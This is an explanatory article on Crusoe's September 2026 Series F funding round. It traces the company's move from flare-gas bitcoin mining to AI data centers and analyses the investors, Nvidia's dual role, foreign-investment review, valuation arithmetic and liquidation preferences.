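# Crusoe's September 2026 funding round at a $30.9 billion valuation

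## What is Crusoe, and how did it come to build data centers for AI?

Crusoe is a Denver company that builds data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and rents out computing power. On 17 September 2026, it announced the initial closing of a $3.9 billion funding round, a sale of new shares to private investors. The price those investors paid valued the company at $30.9 billion, including the new money, as Dina reported in *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (2026).

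Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018 to run bitcoin-mining computers on natural gas that oil producers would otherwise burn off at the well. Bitcoin mining was its main business for most of its history. The company began renting out AI chips in 2022, started work on a very large data center in Abilene, Texas, in 2024, and agreed to sell the mining business in 2025.

### Bitcoin from waste gas

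Lochmiller and Cavness went to the same Denver school. Lochmiller studied mathematics, physics and computer science, worked as a trader and helped start a cryptocurrency hedge fund. Cavness trained as a geologist and worked on power projects and in energy banking. In *Crusoe*, a profile for Contrary Research, Segal, Anderson and Aggarawal (2025) trace the company to a 2017 hiking trip, when the two friends decided to look for "stranded" energy, which has no practical route to a buyer, and put computers next to it. They named the company after Defoe's stranded sailor, Robinson Crusoe.

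The stranded energy they had in mind was the natural gas that comes up with oil and water at oil wells. Trucks can take the liquids away, but gas needs a pipeline, and at a remote well the pipeline often costs more than the gas would earn. So the producer burns the gas on the spot, a practice called flaring. Segal and colleagues estimate that flaring wastes more than 150 billion cubic meters of gas a year worldwide.

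Crusoe bought gas cheaply from oil companies because producers without a pipeline had no better offer. Kohler reported the payments in *Denver company that taps gas waste to mine bitcoin acquires manufacturer* (2022). NYDIG (2025), the bitcoin firm that later agreed to buy the business, described the direct cost of the resulting electricity as near zero.

Bitcoin mining was a good use for such power. *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map* (Weiss, 2025) describes crypto mining as using computers to process transactions and secure a cryptocurrency's network. The computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the network pays the winner in new bitcoin. Electricity is the main running cost, and a bitcoin mined in a North Dakota oil field sells for the same price as one mined anywhere else. The machines also need very little internet bandwidth, and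 if the gas supply falters, a miner loses only the income from the hours they are off.

Crusoe therefore took the computers to the gas. At each site it installed a generator, fueled it with gas that the producer would otherwise have flared, and used the electricity to run a modular data center, which is a factory-built enclosure full of computers. Each unit was small enough to move by road and stayed at a site for roughly one to three years. By June 2022 the company was running about 100 of these units in Montana, North Dakota and Colorado and using around 10 million cubic feet of gas a day.

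There was also an environmental case, and in its early years Crusoe presented itself as a climate company. Cavness told Kohler that about 7% of the gas passes through a flare unburned, and that gas is mostly methane, which in the short term traps some 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide. A generator burns the gas far more completely, so it releases less methane, though it still emits carbon dioxide.

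### From mining chips to AI chips

In April 2022 Crusoe (2022) announced $505 million of new capital. Investors provided $350 million in equity by buying new shares, which gave them part-ownership of the company but no date on which they could demand their money back. The rest was debt, in credit lines that lenders agreed could grow to $155 million. Crusoe would have to repay whatever it borrowed on those lines with interest, however the business was doing.

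Private companies usually sell equity in rounds and letter them in order. Crusoe's 2022 sale was its Series C, followed by Series D in December 2024, Series E in October 2025, and Series F in September 2026.

The April 2022 announcement also introduced a trial version of Crusoe Cloud, a service that let customers rent computers over the internet. It offered two Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the A100 and the A40. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing many simple calculations at the same time. AI models also require this kind of calculation, and people in the industry mostly mean GPUs when they talk about AI chips.

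Bitcoin-mining chips can only mine bitcoin, but GPUs can serve many kinds of customer. AI companies use them for both training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model each time a user asks it something. Inference takes far fewer chips than training, as Dina notes, and can happen at much smaller sites.

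Crusoe put its first rental GPUs in a data center in rural Montana and then added sites in Texas and Virginia. It launched a trial version of Crusoe Cloud in 2022, which accounts of the company often give as the year the service launched. Crusoe planned a public launch for later that year but opened the service to all customers only in December 2024, according to Latitude Media's *The rise of Crusoe and its $600 million bet on AI infrastructure*.

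Two months after the trial began, Crusoe bought Easter-Owens Electric, a family firm founded in 1955 in the Denver area. The firm made electrical systems and modular data centers, and had been a major supplier to Crusoe since 2020. Crusoe took on about 70 employees and 87,322 square feet of leased buildings, and did not disclose the price. It bought the firm to make more containers for the oil fields, but the purchase turned out to matter more for AI. Large data centers need a lot of switchgear, the equipment that controls and distributes a building's electricity, and switchgear was scarce. Lochmiller, the chief executive, has said that outside suppliers quoted up to 100 weeks for it, so Crusoe set up a factory and now makes its own in 22 weeks. His comparison uses the longest quote, but even a smaller saving would matter a lot on a project that customers want within a year or two.

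Crusoe was still expanding its bitcoin business in October 2022, when it bought the operating assets of Great American Mining, another flare-gas miner (Crusoe, 2022). It changed direction in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for GPUs. Late that year, it borrowed $200 million from the investment firm Upper90 to buy more Nvidia chips, including the newer H100.

Lochmiller later told CNBC that Crusoe had been building its AI business "since the start of the company", but its revenue shifted to AI later than that suggests. Sacra's *Crusoe pivots to AI infrastructure* estimates that mining still brought in about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 55% in 2024, while the AI cloud's share rose from 14% to 45%. Sacra is an outside research firm and Crusoe is a private company, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The shift toward AI is probably real, though, because by March 2025 Cavness was saying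 that AI made up most of Crusoe's revenue.

### Abilene, and the end of mining

Construction began in June 2024 on the Abilene campus, a group of data center buildings that share one site and one power supply. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked on the project's financing for Crusoe, describes a first phase of two buildings and more than 200 megawatts. Many people know Abilene as the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion AI infrastructure venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, seven months after construction began.

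Developers describe a data center by the electric power it can draw, usually in megawatts, because power is the hardest thing to get and the hardest to change afterwards. The chips inside will be out of date in a few years, and their replacements may do several times as much work, but the power connection stays. A watt measures how fast something uses energy. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, very roughly the average draw of 800,000 American homes. The plan for Abilene that Segal and colleagues describe has about 450,000 GPUs on 1.2 GW, or roughly 2,700 watts per chip, including power for cooling, networking and the rest of the server.

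Abilene was far larger than anything Crusoe had built in the oil fields, and the needs of its bitcoin and AI businesses were also diverging. CNBC's *Crusoe Energy sells bitcoin mining unit*, from March 2025, lists differences in uptime, scalability and energy sourcing. Uptime is the clearest difference, because a bitcoin miner can tolerate losing power when a well stops producing, while an AI training run links thousands of chips and one failure can halt the whole run. Crusoe now advertises 99.98% uptime for its cloud, which allows less than two hours of interruption a year.

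On 25 March 2025, Crusoe and NYDIG announced that NYDIG would buy Crusoe's bitcoin mining operation, including its flare-gas technology. According to Crusoe (2025), the operation had more than 425 modular data centers in seven US states and Argentina, with over 250 megawatts of capacity, and about 135 employees would move to NYDIG. NYDIG's higher figure of over 270 megawatts was for generating equipment rather than data centers. Crusoe estimated that the operation did about 1% of the world's bitcoin mining. The companies did not disclose the price.

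Crusoe agreed to the sale in March 2025, but regulators still had to approve it. By 24 October 2025, when Crusoe (2025) announced its Series E round, the company described the sale as complete and its focus on AI infrastructure as "exclusive". However, it kept a financial interest in the bitcoin mines it no longer ran, as the deal was to make it the second-largest shareholder in the combined bitcoin business, behind NYDIG's parent, Stone Ridge.

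It also gave up its original energy source, flare gas. According to Segal and colleagues, flare gas supplied 87% of Crusoe's energy at its peak in 2024. On the day of the announcement, Lochmiller and Cavness (2025), in *Powering the future of AI, responsibly*, argued that Crusoe was keeping its founding idea of taking data centers to the energy, now with whatever mix of sources suited each site. But the company's description of itself has changed. In March 2025 its stated mission was to align the future of computing with the future of the climate. By October the mission was to "accelerate the abundance of energy and intelligence", though the company still called its product environmentally friendly. In its June 2026 statement, Crusoe (2026) had replaced "environmentally friendly" with "energy-first".

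### The three businesses in 2026

Crusoe's largest customers are hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing services on an enormous scale, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. AI cloud companies, or neoclouds, are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. The best known is CoreWeave, whose history is similar to Crusoe's. It began as a crypto miner in 2016, turned to AI, and listed on the stock market in March 2025. Crusoe is also an AI cloud company, but it builds data centers for hyperscalers too, so Oracle and Microsoft are its customers in one business and its competitors in another.

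Crusoe's first business is developing data center campuses. It finds a site, arranges the power, and puts up the buildings, so the customer gets a data center ready for its computers. Oracle leases the first Abilene campus, which OpenAI uses. In June 2026 Crusoe had contracts with hyperscalers for five campuses, four in Texas and one in Missouri. Its main selling point is speed. Crusoe says most developers secure the power before they build, whereas it does both at once and ships in electrical equipment already assembled in its own factories. The first two buildings at Abilene went into service in September 2025, about fifteen months after construction began. That is a little longer than the "one year" Crusoe gives, but still quick for a project of that size.

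Crusoe's second business, Crusoe Cloud, rents out GPUs that Crusoe installs and runs. Customers can pay by the hour, get a discount for "spot" capacity that Crusoe may take back when others need it, or sign a contract that reserves chips for years. Crusoe also sells managed inference, in which it runs the model and the customer sends requests. Many of the customers are young AI companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and Together AI, but Databricks, Sony and MIT have also used the service. Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, of a five-year agreement with the trading firm Jane Street worth around $13 billion.

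Crusoe's third business is manufacturing. Easter-Owens, which Crusoe bought and renamed Crusoe Industries, has expanded from its original plant in Arvada, Colorado, to sites in Oklahoma and Louisiana. It makes switchgear, electrical enclosures and power distribution equipment. Much of this goes into Crusoe's own projects, helping them open sooner for customers, but Crusoe promised at the time of the purchase to keep supplying outside buyers too.

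The factories also make Spark, a small data center that is trucked to its site with cooling, fire suppression and power distribution already installed. Buyers avoid a long construction project, and Crusoe can use the same units to add capacity to its own cloud. The Real Deal's *Denver company invests $200 million for data center factory* (2026) reported that Cavness gave speed of delivery as the main reason for building a new Spark factory in Colorado. Spark's form derives from the boxes that Crusoe used to park beside oil wells. Each unit draws about one megawatt, according to Forbes, so it would take about 1,200 of them to match the power of the first Abilene campus.

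## What was agreed in September 2026, and who invested?

Atreides Management, Mubadala Capital and Valor Equity Partners co-led the Series F, according to Dina's account of Crusoe's statement announcing the initial closing. Lead investors negotiate the price and main terms with the company and usually invest some of the largest sums. The other investors then buy on the same terms. The $30.9 billion valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new investment. Lochmiller gave the same number to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026).

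### From March to September

The round took about six months to put together. In March, Axios (2026) reported that Crusoe was raising a "pre-IPO" round, meant to come shortly before a stock market listing, at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. On 2 July Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Crusoe was in talks to raise about $3 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) cautioned in *Crusoe reportedly in talks to raise $3 billion, tripling its valuation* that nobody had disclosed the terms, the structure or the lead investors, so the valuation could still change before the deal was signed.

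On 3 September, Bloomberg's sources said that Crusoe had raised more than $3 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026). Bloomberg reported the cloud contract with Jane Street the same day, and Reuters relayed its sources' view that the contract had helped attract interest in the fundraising. Crusoe had not yet announced anything, and tbreak noted that the final size and terms were unconfirmed. Two weeks later, the company gave the total as $3.9 billion.

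Crusoe called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it accepted. Outsiders cannot check that, and Crusoe used the same word for its previous round, but the change in the figures is consistent with it. The amount raised went from about $3 billion to $3.9 billion, and the valuation from about $30 billion to $30.9 billion. MENA Startup Digest's *Mubadala-Backed Crusoe Raises More Than $3B at $30B Valuation* describes the early September valuation as post-money. If the July figure was also post-money, the valuation rose only because Crusoe raised more new money, and the share price stayed about the same as in July. Crusoe seems to have used the extra demand to sell more shares rather than raise the price. This is a rough inference, because the early figures were round numbers from unnamed people. The final price was also near the bottom of the range that Axios gave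 in March.

### What an initial closing is

At a closing, investors hand over their money and the company issues their shares. A large private round can have several closings. Investors who are ready buy on the first date, and the agreement lets others buy at the same price over the following weeks or months, up to an agreed total. An investor whose investment committee meets only once a quarter, for example, need not delay the others.

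The $3.9 billion could therefore be the amount investors had paid by 17 September or the planned size of the whole round. Crusoe's earlier announcements suggest the second. In December 2024, Crusoe (2024) said that it "has closed" its $600 million Series D. In October 2025, it announced "the initial closing of its anticipated $1.375 billion Series E round" and an "expected" valuation, so the $1.375 billion was clearly the total for a round still in progress. Crusoe used the phrase "initial closing" again in September 2026. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, since Dina's account of the new statement does not include "anticipated" or "expected".

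Several outlets omitted Crusoe's own qualification that this was an "initial closing". The Datatech Times' *Crusoe raises $3.9bn Series F at $30.9bn valuation for AI infrastructure* (2026), which an AI assistant drafted from the company's announcement, reports that Crusoe closed the round. So does ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the *Journal*'s article. Neither gives evidence that all the money had arrived.

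Neither Dina nor TechSpot reports how much of the $3.9 billion Crusoe has already received, or gives a date for a second closing. A regulatory filing could settle this. Companies that sell shares privately in the United States usually file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the amount left to sell.

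The reports also don't describe the rights that came with the shares. Investors in rounds like this usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack, such as repayment ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company is sold. These rights can be valuable, especially if the company later struggles.

### The three co-leads

Atreides Management is a Boston investment firm that Gavin Baker founded in 2019, after years of running a large technology fund at Fidelity. It buys shares in listed and private technology companies for institutions and wealthy clients. The law firm Cooley, which advised Crusoe on its Series E, lists Atreides among that round's ordinary participants in *Crusoe Announces $1.375 Billion Oversubscribed Series E* (2025). Less than a year later, Atreides was a lead investor in the September 2026 round.

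Valor Equity Partners is a Chicago firm that invests for pension funds and other institutions. Antonio Gracias founded and runs the firm, which is best known for backing Tesla and SpaceX early. Valor took part in Crusoe's Series D and co-led the Series E.

Reports disagree about the third co-lead's role and name. Early in September, MENA Startup Digest and tbreak relayed Bloomberg's reporting that Atreides and Valor were leading the round and Mubadala Capital was only taking part. By 17 September, Mubadala was a co-lead. It may have raised its commitment in between, or Bloomberg's sources may have had incomplete information. Either way, Crusoe's statement is the better authority on who led its round.

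Dina and The Datatech Times name Mubadala Capital as an investor, while TechSpot and ServerNews, which both draw on the *Journal*, name Mubadala Investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) describes Mubadala Capital as the asset management arm of Mubadala Investment Company, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Mubadala Capital is more likely to be the right name, since Dina takes it from the company's statement and it was also the name in the 2025 round.

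The difference matters somewhat in practice because the parent invests Abu Dhabi's money, while Mubadala Capital also manages money for outside clients. Arabian Business puts Mubadala Capital's assets under management at more than $430 billion, a total that grew substantially in 2025 when the firm bought CI Financial, a Canadian wealth manager. Nobody has said which pool of money paid for the Crusoe shares, so although the investor is state-owned, some of the money may have come from outside clients.

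EnterpriseAM traces Mubadala's involvement in Crusoe to the Series C in 2022, when the company was still mostly a bitcoin miner.

All three lead investors already owned shares in Crusoe. Existing shareholders have seen the company's accounts over time and should know it better than a newcomer, which makes the price they accepted stronger evidence of Crusoe's value. But a high price in a new round also raises the value they can report for the shares they already hold, so they have less reason to bargain hard. They still had to put in money at that price, and some investors with no known earlier shares paid it too.

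### The other investors

Dina names six more investors after the lead investors: Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel co-founded; GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves; Nvidia; the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund; Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that specializes in AI; and TPG, a large American private equity firm. A further list has 29 names.

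The table compares the main investors with the lists Crusoe released for its previous two rounds. An investor marked "not named" may still have invested, because the Series D list was partial and investors can also buy shares privately from existing holders.

| Investor | Series D, December 2024 | Series E, October 2025 | Series F, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atreides Management | Not named | Took part | Co-led |
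| Mubadala | Took part | Co-led | Co-led |
| Valor Equity Partners | Took part | Co-led | Co-led |
| Founders Fund | Led | Took part | Took part |
| Nvidia | Took part | Took part | Took part |
| Fidelity | Took part | Took part | Took part |
| Radical Ventures | Not named | Took part | Took part |
| GIC | Not named | Not named | Took part |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Not named | Not named | Took part |
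| TPG | Not named | Not named | Took part |

Deutscher (2026), in *AI data center builder Crusoe reportedly raising $3B at $30B valuation*, observed in July that late rounds often draw on existing backers, and this one did. The newcomers are mostly very large institutions. They include GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and TPG, and seem to include the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford and the American fund manager ARK Invest. Neither fund manager is on the Series E list that Cooley and MergerLinks' *Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala Capital led a $1.375bn Series E* (2025) reproduce.

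SemiAnalysis, one of the smaller investors, is a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers and rates companies that rent out GPUs. Converge Digest's account of the Series E lists recognition from that rating system among Crusoe's achievements. SemiAnalysis now owns shares in a company it rates. That does not make its ratings wrong, but it is relevant to anyone who uses them to compare Crusoe with a rival.

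None of these reports gives the amount that any single investor put in or mentions new board seats, and MENA Startup Digest states that the size of Mubadala Capital's investment was undisclosed. The Series F investors together bought about 12.6% of the company ($3.9 billion of $30.9 billion), so each investor bought less than that. Investors who already held shares own more than they bought in this round, but their totals are not public.

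According to the *Journal*'s sources, as ServerNews relays them, Crusoe's directors were at times unhappy with how many businesses it was in and suggested narrowing them. Lochmiller answered that working across all of them lets Crusoe see how demand is changing and so build better data centers. The new investors have backed the company with its broad range of businesses, and part of their money will go into another product line, the Spark units.

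### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia has bought shares in Crusoe in three consecutive funding rounds, and Crusoe buys Nvidia's chips for its cloud. Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing because the money a supplier invests can return to it as sales.

Suppose Nvidia invested $100 million in Crusoe, and Crusoe spent all of it on Nvidia chips that cost $30 million to make. Nvidia would get its $100 million back as revenue and would also own $100 million of Crusoe shares. In effect, it would have paid for those shares with chips that cost it $30 million. Nvidia's accounts would show $100 million of sales, but Crusoe would have paid for the chips with Nvidia's own money.

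When a supplier funds its customers' purchases, demand looks stronger than it is. The supplier's risks are also more concentrated, since a slump in AI would cut both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in its customers. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent young phone and internet companies money to buy their equipment. When many of those companies failed around 2001, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers.

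Nvidia responded to the general criticism in a late 2025 memo to analysts, arguing that its investments are small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backs get most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. Both claims are about Nvidia's portfolio as a whole, so they don't show whether the criticism applies to a particular company.

The circle looks fairly small in Crusoe's case. Nvidia was one of dozens of investors in the $3.9 billion round, so its share was probably modest, though the figure is not public. Its investment is also less dangerous to Crusoe than the telecom loans were to their borrowers, because Crusoe does not have to repay it. The concern mostly applies to Crusoe Cloud, because campus customers such as Oracle bring their own computers. Even there, if the reported terms are right, Jane Street alone, which earns its money by trading securities, will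 pay Crusoe over three times the amount raised in the round. Deutscher also notes that the cloud offers chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, so Nvidia's stake has not made Crusoe an exclusive customer.

Outsiders cannot see whether Nvidia's shareholding in Crusoe affects the terms on which it sells Crusoe GPUs. Nvidia has an interest in the success of companies it partly owns, and when GPUs are scarce, early delivery can be worth more to a cloud company than a discount. Rivals without Nvidia's backing might reasonably worry that their orders will be filled later. I know of no evidence that Crusoe has had preferential treatment.

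Nvidia is not the only supplier among the shareholders. The Series E investors included Supermicro, which makes servers, and DPR Construction, a building contractor.

### State-owned shareholders and foreign-investment review

Three state-owned investors, from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore, took part in the Series F. Money linked to Abu Dhabi's government also backs Stargate, the venture that uses the Abilene campus Crusoe built. When OpenAI announced Stargate, it listed MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund that Mubadala helped to found, as one of the venture's first four equity funders.

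The worry is that the governments behind such investors may want more than a financial return. A large shareholder might learn sensitive information about how a data center works or who uses it, or press the company to favor its own country's projects. The United States treats advanced AI chips as strategic goods and restricts their export, so it is natural to ask who owns the data centers that house them.

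Supporters reply that the money pays for construction in America. UAE Preferred, a website that appears to promote Emirati investment, said of the Series E that the partnership "strengthens the critical compute infrastructure essential to American AI leadership". The source is biased, but the point is fair, since the campuses are in Texas and Missouri, under American law, and their main customers are American companies. A minority shareholder also has no general right to enter a data center or look at a customer's data. Its influence depends on the rights it negotiated, which are not public.

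The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, examines these questions. It looks only at risks to national security. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions such as limits on an investor's access to information, or send the case to the president, who can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

CFIUS has long been able to review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control depends on whether the investor could decide important matters, not on a fixed percentage. In 2018 Congress extended CFIUS's reach to some minority investments. These are covered if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and if the investor also gets a board or observer seat, access to important nonpublic technical information, or a say in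 certain major decisions. An investor that gets only shares and ordinary financial reports generally falls outside the extended rules.

It is unclear whether Crusoe is a business of this kind. The Treasury's 2020 regulations list the types of infrastructure that count, and the only data centers listed as such are those at the landing stations of undersea cables. A company can still qualify in other ways, such as by running power plants that form part of the main electricity grid or by holding certain personal data.

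Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. One exception is when an investor that is at least 49% held by a single foreign government acquires 25% or more of the votes in a business of the kinds above. That investor has to notify CFIUS before the deal closes. The Series F shares come to about an eighth of Crusoe, so GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority are very unlikely to have reached 25% through this round. Mubadala is harder to judge because it also bought shares in the previous three rounds and its total holding is undisclosed.

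None of the reports on the round mentions a CFIUS filing or review. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the law requires the committee to keep its cases confidential and companies often don't disclose them. CFIUS can also review a deal after it closes if the parties did not submit it beforehand.

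## What does a valuation of $30.9 billion mean?

The $30.9 billion is the price Series F investors paid per share, about $206, multiplied by Crusoe's total of about 150 million shares. Those investors bought about an eighth of the company, and nobody has offered to buy all of it for $30.9 billion. The valuation assumes that the remaining shares are worth the same price.

### How the number is calculated

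The share count used to calculate a post-money valuation is usually "fully diluted". It includes shares that people already own and shares that the company has promised or set aside, such as those for employees with options to buy them later at a fixed price.

The valuation comes from Crusoe's statement, as Dina reported it. The share price comes from Forge Global's *Crusoe stock*, a listing on a marketplace for shares in private companies. Dividing one by the other gives the number of shares:

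$30.9 billion ÷ $205.97 = about 150 million shares

Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, which is the value the investors put on Crusoe before they added their cash:

$30.9 billion − $3.9 billion = $27.0 billion

The new investors' stake is 12.6%, which is the amount they invested divided by the post-money valuation. Dividing by the pre-money valuation gives 14.4%, which is too high because the pre-money valuation excludes the shares they bought.

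This arithmetic assumes that all $3.9 billion bought new shares. In some rounds, part of the money goes to employees or early investors selling their shares instead of to the company. If $500 million had gone to such sellers, Crusoe would have received only $3.4 billion and the pre-money valuation would be $27.5 billion. That doesn't seem to have happened here. Forge lists about 18.9 million Series F shares, which come to $3.9 billion at $205.97 each.

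The $30.9 billion figure also assumes that every investor completes the purchase, and Crusoe has announced only an initial closing. If it sold only $3 billion of shares, the price per share would be the same but the post-money valuation would be $30.0 billion. The previous round, the Series E, may also have closed in stages, because Crusoe expected funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to join at a later closing. Nasdaq Private Market's *Crusoe Stock*, another marketplace listing, gives only $1.16 billion for that round, while Forge gives the full $1.37 billion. The lower figure could be what Crusoe had raised at the first closing.

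### The earlier rounds

The table compares the Series F with the three rounds before it. The share counts are approximate because they are the valuation divided by the share price.

| Round | Date | Amount announced | Lead investors | Post-money valuation | Price per share | Implied number of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series C | April 2022 | $350 million | G2 Venture Partners | $1.75 billion | $29.17 | 60 million |
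| Series D | December 2024 | $600 million | Founders Fund | $2.8 billion | $29.17 | 96 million |
| Series E | October 2025 | $1.375 billion | Valor, Mubadala Capital | Over $10 billion | $84.01 | 119 million or more |
| Series F | September 2026 | $3.9 billion | Atreides, Mubadala Capital, Valor | $30.9 billion | $205.97 | 150 million |

The Series C valuation and lead investor come from Pasricha's *Crusoe Energy Valued at $1.75 Billion For Clean Bitcoin Mining*, and the Series D valuation and lead investor come from Crusoe's announcement. The share prices come from Forge. Segal and colleagues give the same Series D price, and Benzinga (2026) gives the same Series E price. However, Benzinga was writing about Forge's data, and Forge, Segal and colleagues, and Benzinga may all have relied on the same filings.

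Investors paid $29.17 a share in both the Series C in April 2022 and the Series D in December 2024. Crusoe's valuation rose by 60%, but Series C investors had made no gain on paper. The valuation rose because the number of shares grew from about 60 million to 96 million. The Series D accounts for about 26.5 million of the extra 36 million. Forge doesn't explain the rest, but growing companies commonly issue shares and options to employees, and sometimes to lenders.

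Some investors in the Series D paid less than the headline price. Forge lists about 8 million shares, which it calls Series D-2, at $23.34, a 20% discount. Discounts of that size are typical of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at the next funding round, so the D-2 investors had probably lent Crusoe money earlier. The $2.8 billion valuation still counts their shares at $29.17. Forge's amounts for the two groups add up to $727 million, more than the $600 million Crusoe announced, and it is unclear why.

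### Did the company triple in value?

Crusoe's valuation roughly tripled in eleven months, from about $10 billion to $30.9 billion. An investor who bought in the Series E did not triple their money, for two reasons.

The increase includes $3.9 billion of the new investors' own cash. It is fairer to compare Crusoe's value just after the Series E, $10 billion, with its value just before the Series F, $27.0 billion, which is 2.7 times as much.

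The other is that Crusoe seems to have issued more shares between the rounds. There were about 119 million after the Series E and about 131 million just before the Series F, so the $27.0 billion was divided among more shares. The increase may be smaller, since Crusoe gave the Series E valuation only as "over $10 billion". The share price, which avoids this problem, rose by a factor of 2.45, from $84.01 to $205.97. At the new price, a $1 million investment in the Series E is worth $2.45 million, whereas a tripling would suggest more than $3 million.

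The gap between growth in valuation and growth in share price is much larger over longer periods. Forge puts the Series A, in December 2019, at $3.84 a share and a valuation of about $103 million. Since then, Crusoe's valuation has risen about 300-fold and its share price about 54-fold. Early investors have still done extremely well, but most of the growth in the valuation came with new shares that other people paid for.

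### What preferred stock adds

The formula values every share at $205.97, whether it is preferred stock or one of the ordinary shares held mostly by founders and employees. Forge's share counts add up to about 103 million preferred shares, which leaves about 47 million ordinary shares and options.

The preferred shareholders' right to be repaid first if the company is sold or closes down is called a liquidation preference. How much it is worth depends on the details:

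- The multiple sets the amount. At 1x, investors get back what they paid. At 2x, they get twice as much.
- Participation decides whether they also share in what is left. Holders of "non-participating" stock must choose. They can take the preference, or they can convert their shares into ordinary ones and take a proportional part of the proceeds. Holders of participating stock get both.
- Seniority settles the order of payment among investors. In some companies all preferred shareholders rank equally, and in others the latest round comes first.

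According to Forge, every round of Crusoe's preferred stock has a 1x, non-participating preference. The Series F ranks first, the Series E second, and so on back to the seed investors of 2019. Dividends don't accumulate, so the preference doesn't grow every year as it does at some companies. Forge warns that it doesn't independently verify the information it receives. It also leaves out rights that can matter a lot, such as a veto over a sale or a guaranteed return when the company goes public.

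These terms are fairly ordinary for a private company. The 1x multiple and the lack of participation are mild, and the seniority favors the newest investors.

Economists often treat a preference as a kind of insurance. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) models preferred stock as giving investors at least their money back, whether the startup does well or badly. Real preferred shareholders have weaker protection because they can collect only what a buyer will pay, and only after lenders are repaid. The lenders' priority matters for a company that borrows as much as Crusoe does.

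### A hypothetical sale for $10 billion

Suppose a buyer paid Crusoe's shareholders a total of $10 billion after the company had settled its debts. No such sale is expected, and the full terms of the Series F are not public.

If all shares had equal rights, each would bring about $67. The Series F investors would get 12.6% of the money, or $1.26 billion, and everyone else would get $8.74 billion.

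If the Series F investors had a senior preference equal to their investment, they would get back all $3.9 billion, instead of the $1.26 billion their shares would otherwise bring. The other shareholders would be left with $6.1 billion, about 30% less than if every share were paid equally. The new investors would therefore lose nothing in a $10 billion sale, which is less than a third of the valuation they had agreed to.

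The earlier investors have preferences too. If Forge's terms are right, the Series E investors would be paid next and would receive $1.375 billion. That would leave about $4.7 billion for the remaining 115 million shares, or $41 each. Investors from the Series D and earlier paid less than $41 a share, so they would do better to give up their preferences and convert to common stock. Employees would therefore get about $41 for each share that is counted at $206 in the valuation.

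The next table repeats the calculation for other sale prices. It counts every option as a share someone already owns, so actual payments would differ somewhat.

| Sale price | Series F investors | Series E investors | Everyone else | Everyone else, per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.1 billion | Nothing | $0 |
| $10 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $41 |
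| $20 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.0 billion | $14.1 billion | $123 |
| $40 billion | $5.0 billion | $4.4 billion | $30.6 billion | $267 |

The preference affects the split at any price below $30.9 billion. Above that, the Series F investors make more by converting, and all the shares are worth the same. Crusoe's preferences add up to about $6.5 billion, so ordinary shareholders, including employees, would get little or nothing from a sale for less than that.

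### What happens to the preference at a stock market listing

Preferred stock usually turns into ordinary shares when a company goes public. The company's charter typically makes this automatic if the offering is above a certain size or price. New investors and the banks that sell the shares don't want earlier shareholders to have first claim on the money. The preferred shareholders can accept the change because a listing lets them sell their shares on the market, usually after a waiting period of several months, without needing a buyer for the whole company.

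Because of the conversion, a disappointing listing can cost the newest investors far more than a disappointing sale. If Crusoe listed at $10 billion instead of selling for that amount, the Series F shares would be worth $1.26 billion, a paper loss of $2.6 billion for their owners.

Some investors negotiate protection against this, such as a veto over any listing below a set price or a guarantee of extra shares if the listing price is too low. Those extra shares dilute everyone else. Forge's page says that each Series F share converts into one ordinary share, but it doesn't cover such guarantees, so the Series F may have one.

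### How much do such terms inflate valuations?

The best-known estimate is from *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017). It studied American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and concluded that the average valuation was 48% above fair value.

Suppose a company sells a tenth of its shares for $100 million, which gives it a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The buyers have a senior 1x preference, and the company has an even chance of ending up worth $1.5 billion or $50 million. In the good case the buyers convert and get $150 million, and in the bad case they take the whole $50 million. They get $100 million on average, which is what they paid, so the price was fair. But the company is worth $775 million on average, so the $1 billion valuation is 29% too high. The buyers paid partly for a share of the business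 and partly for protection, but the formula counts the whole price as payment for the share.

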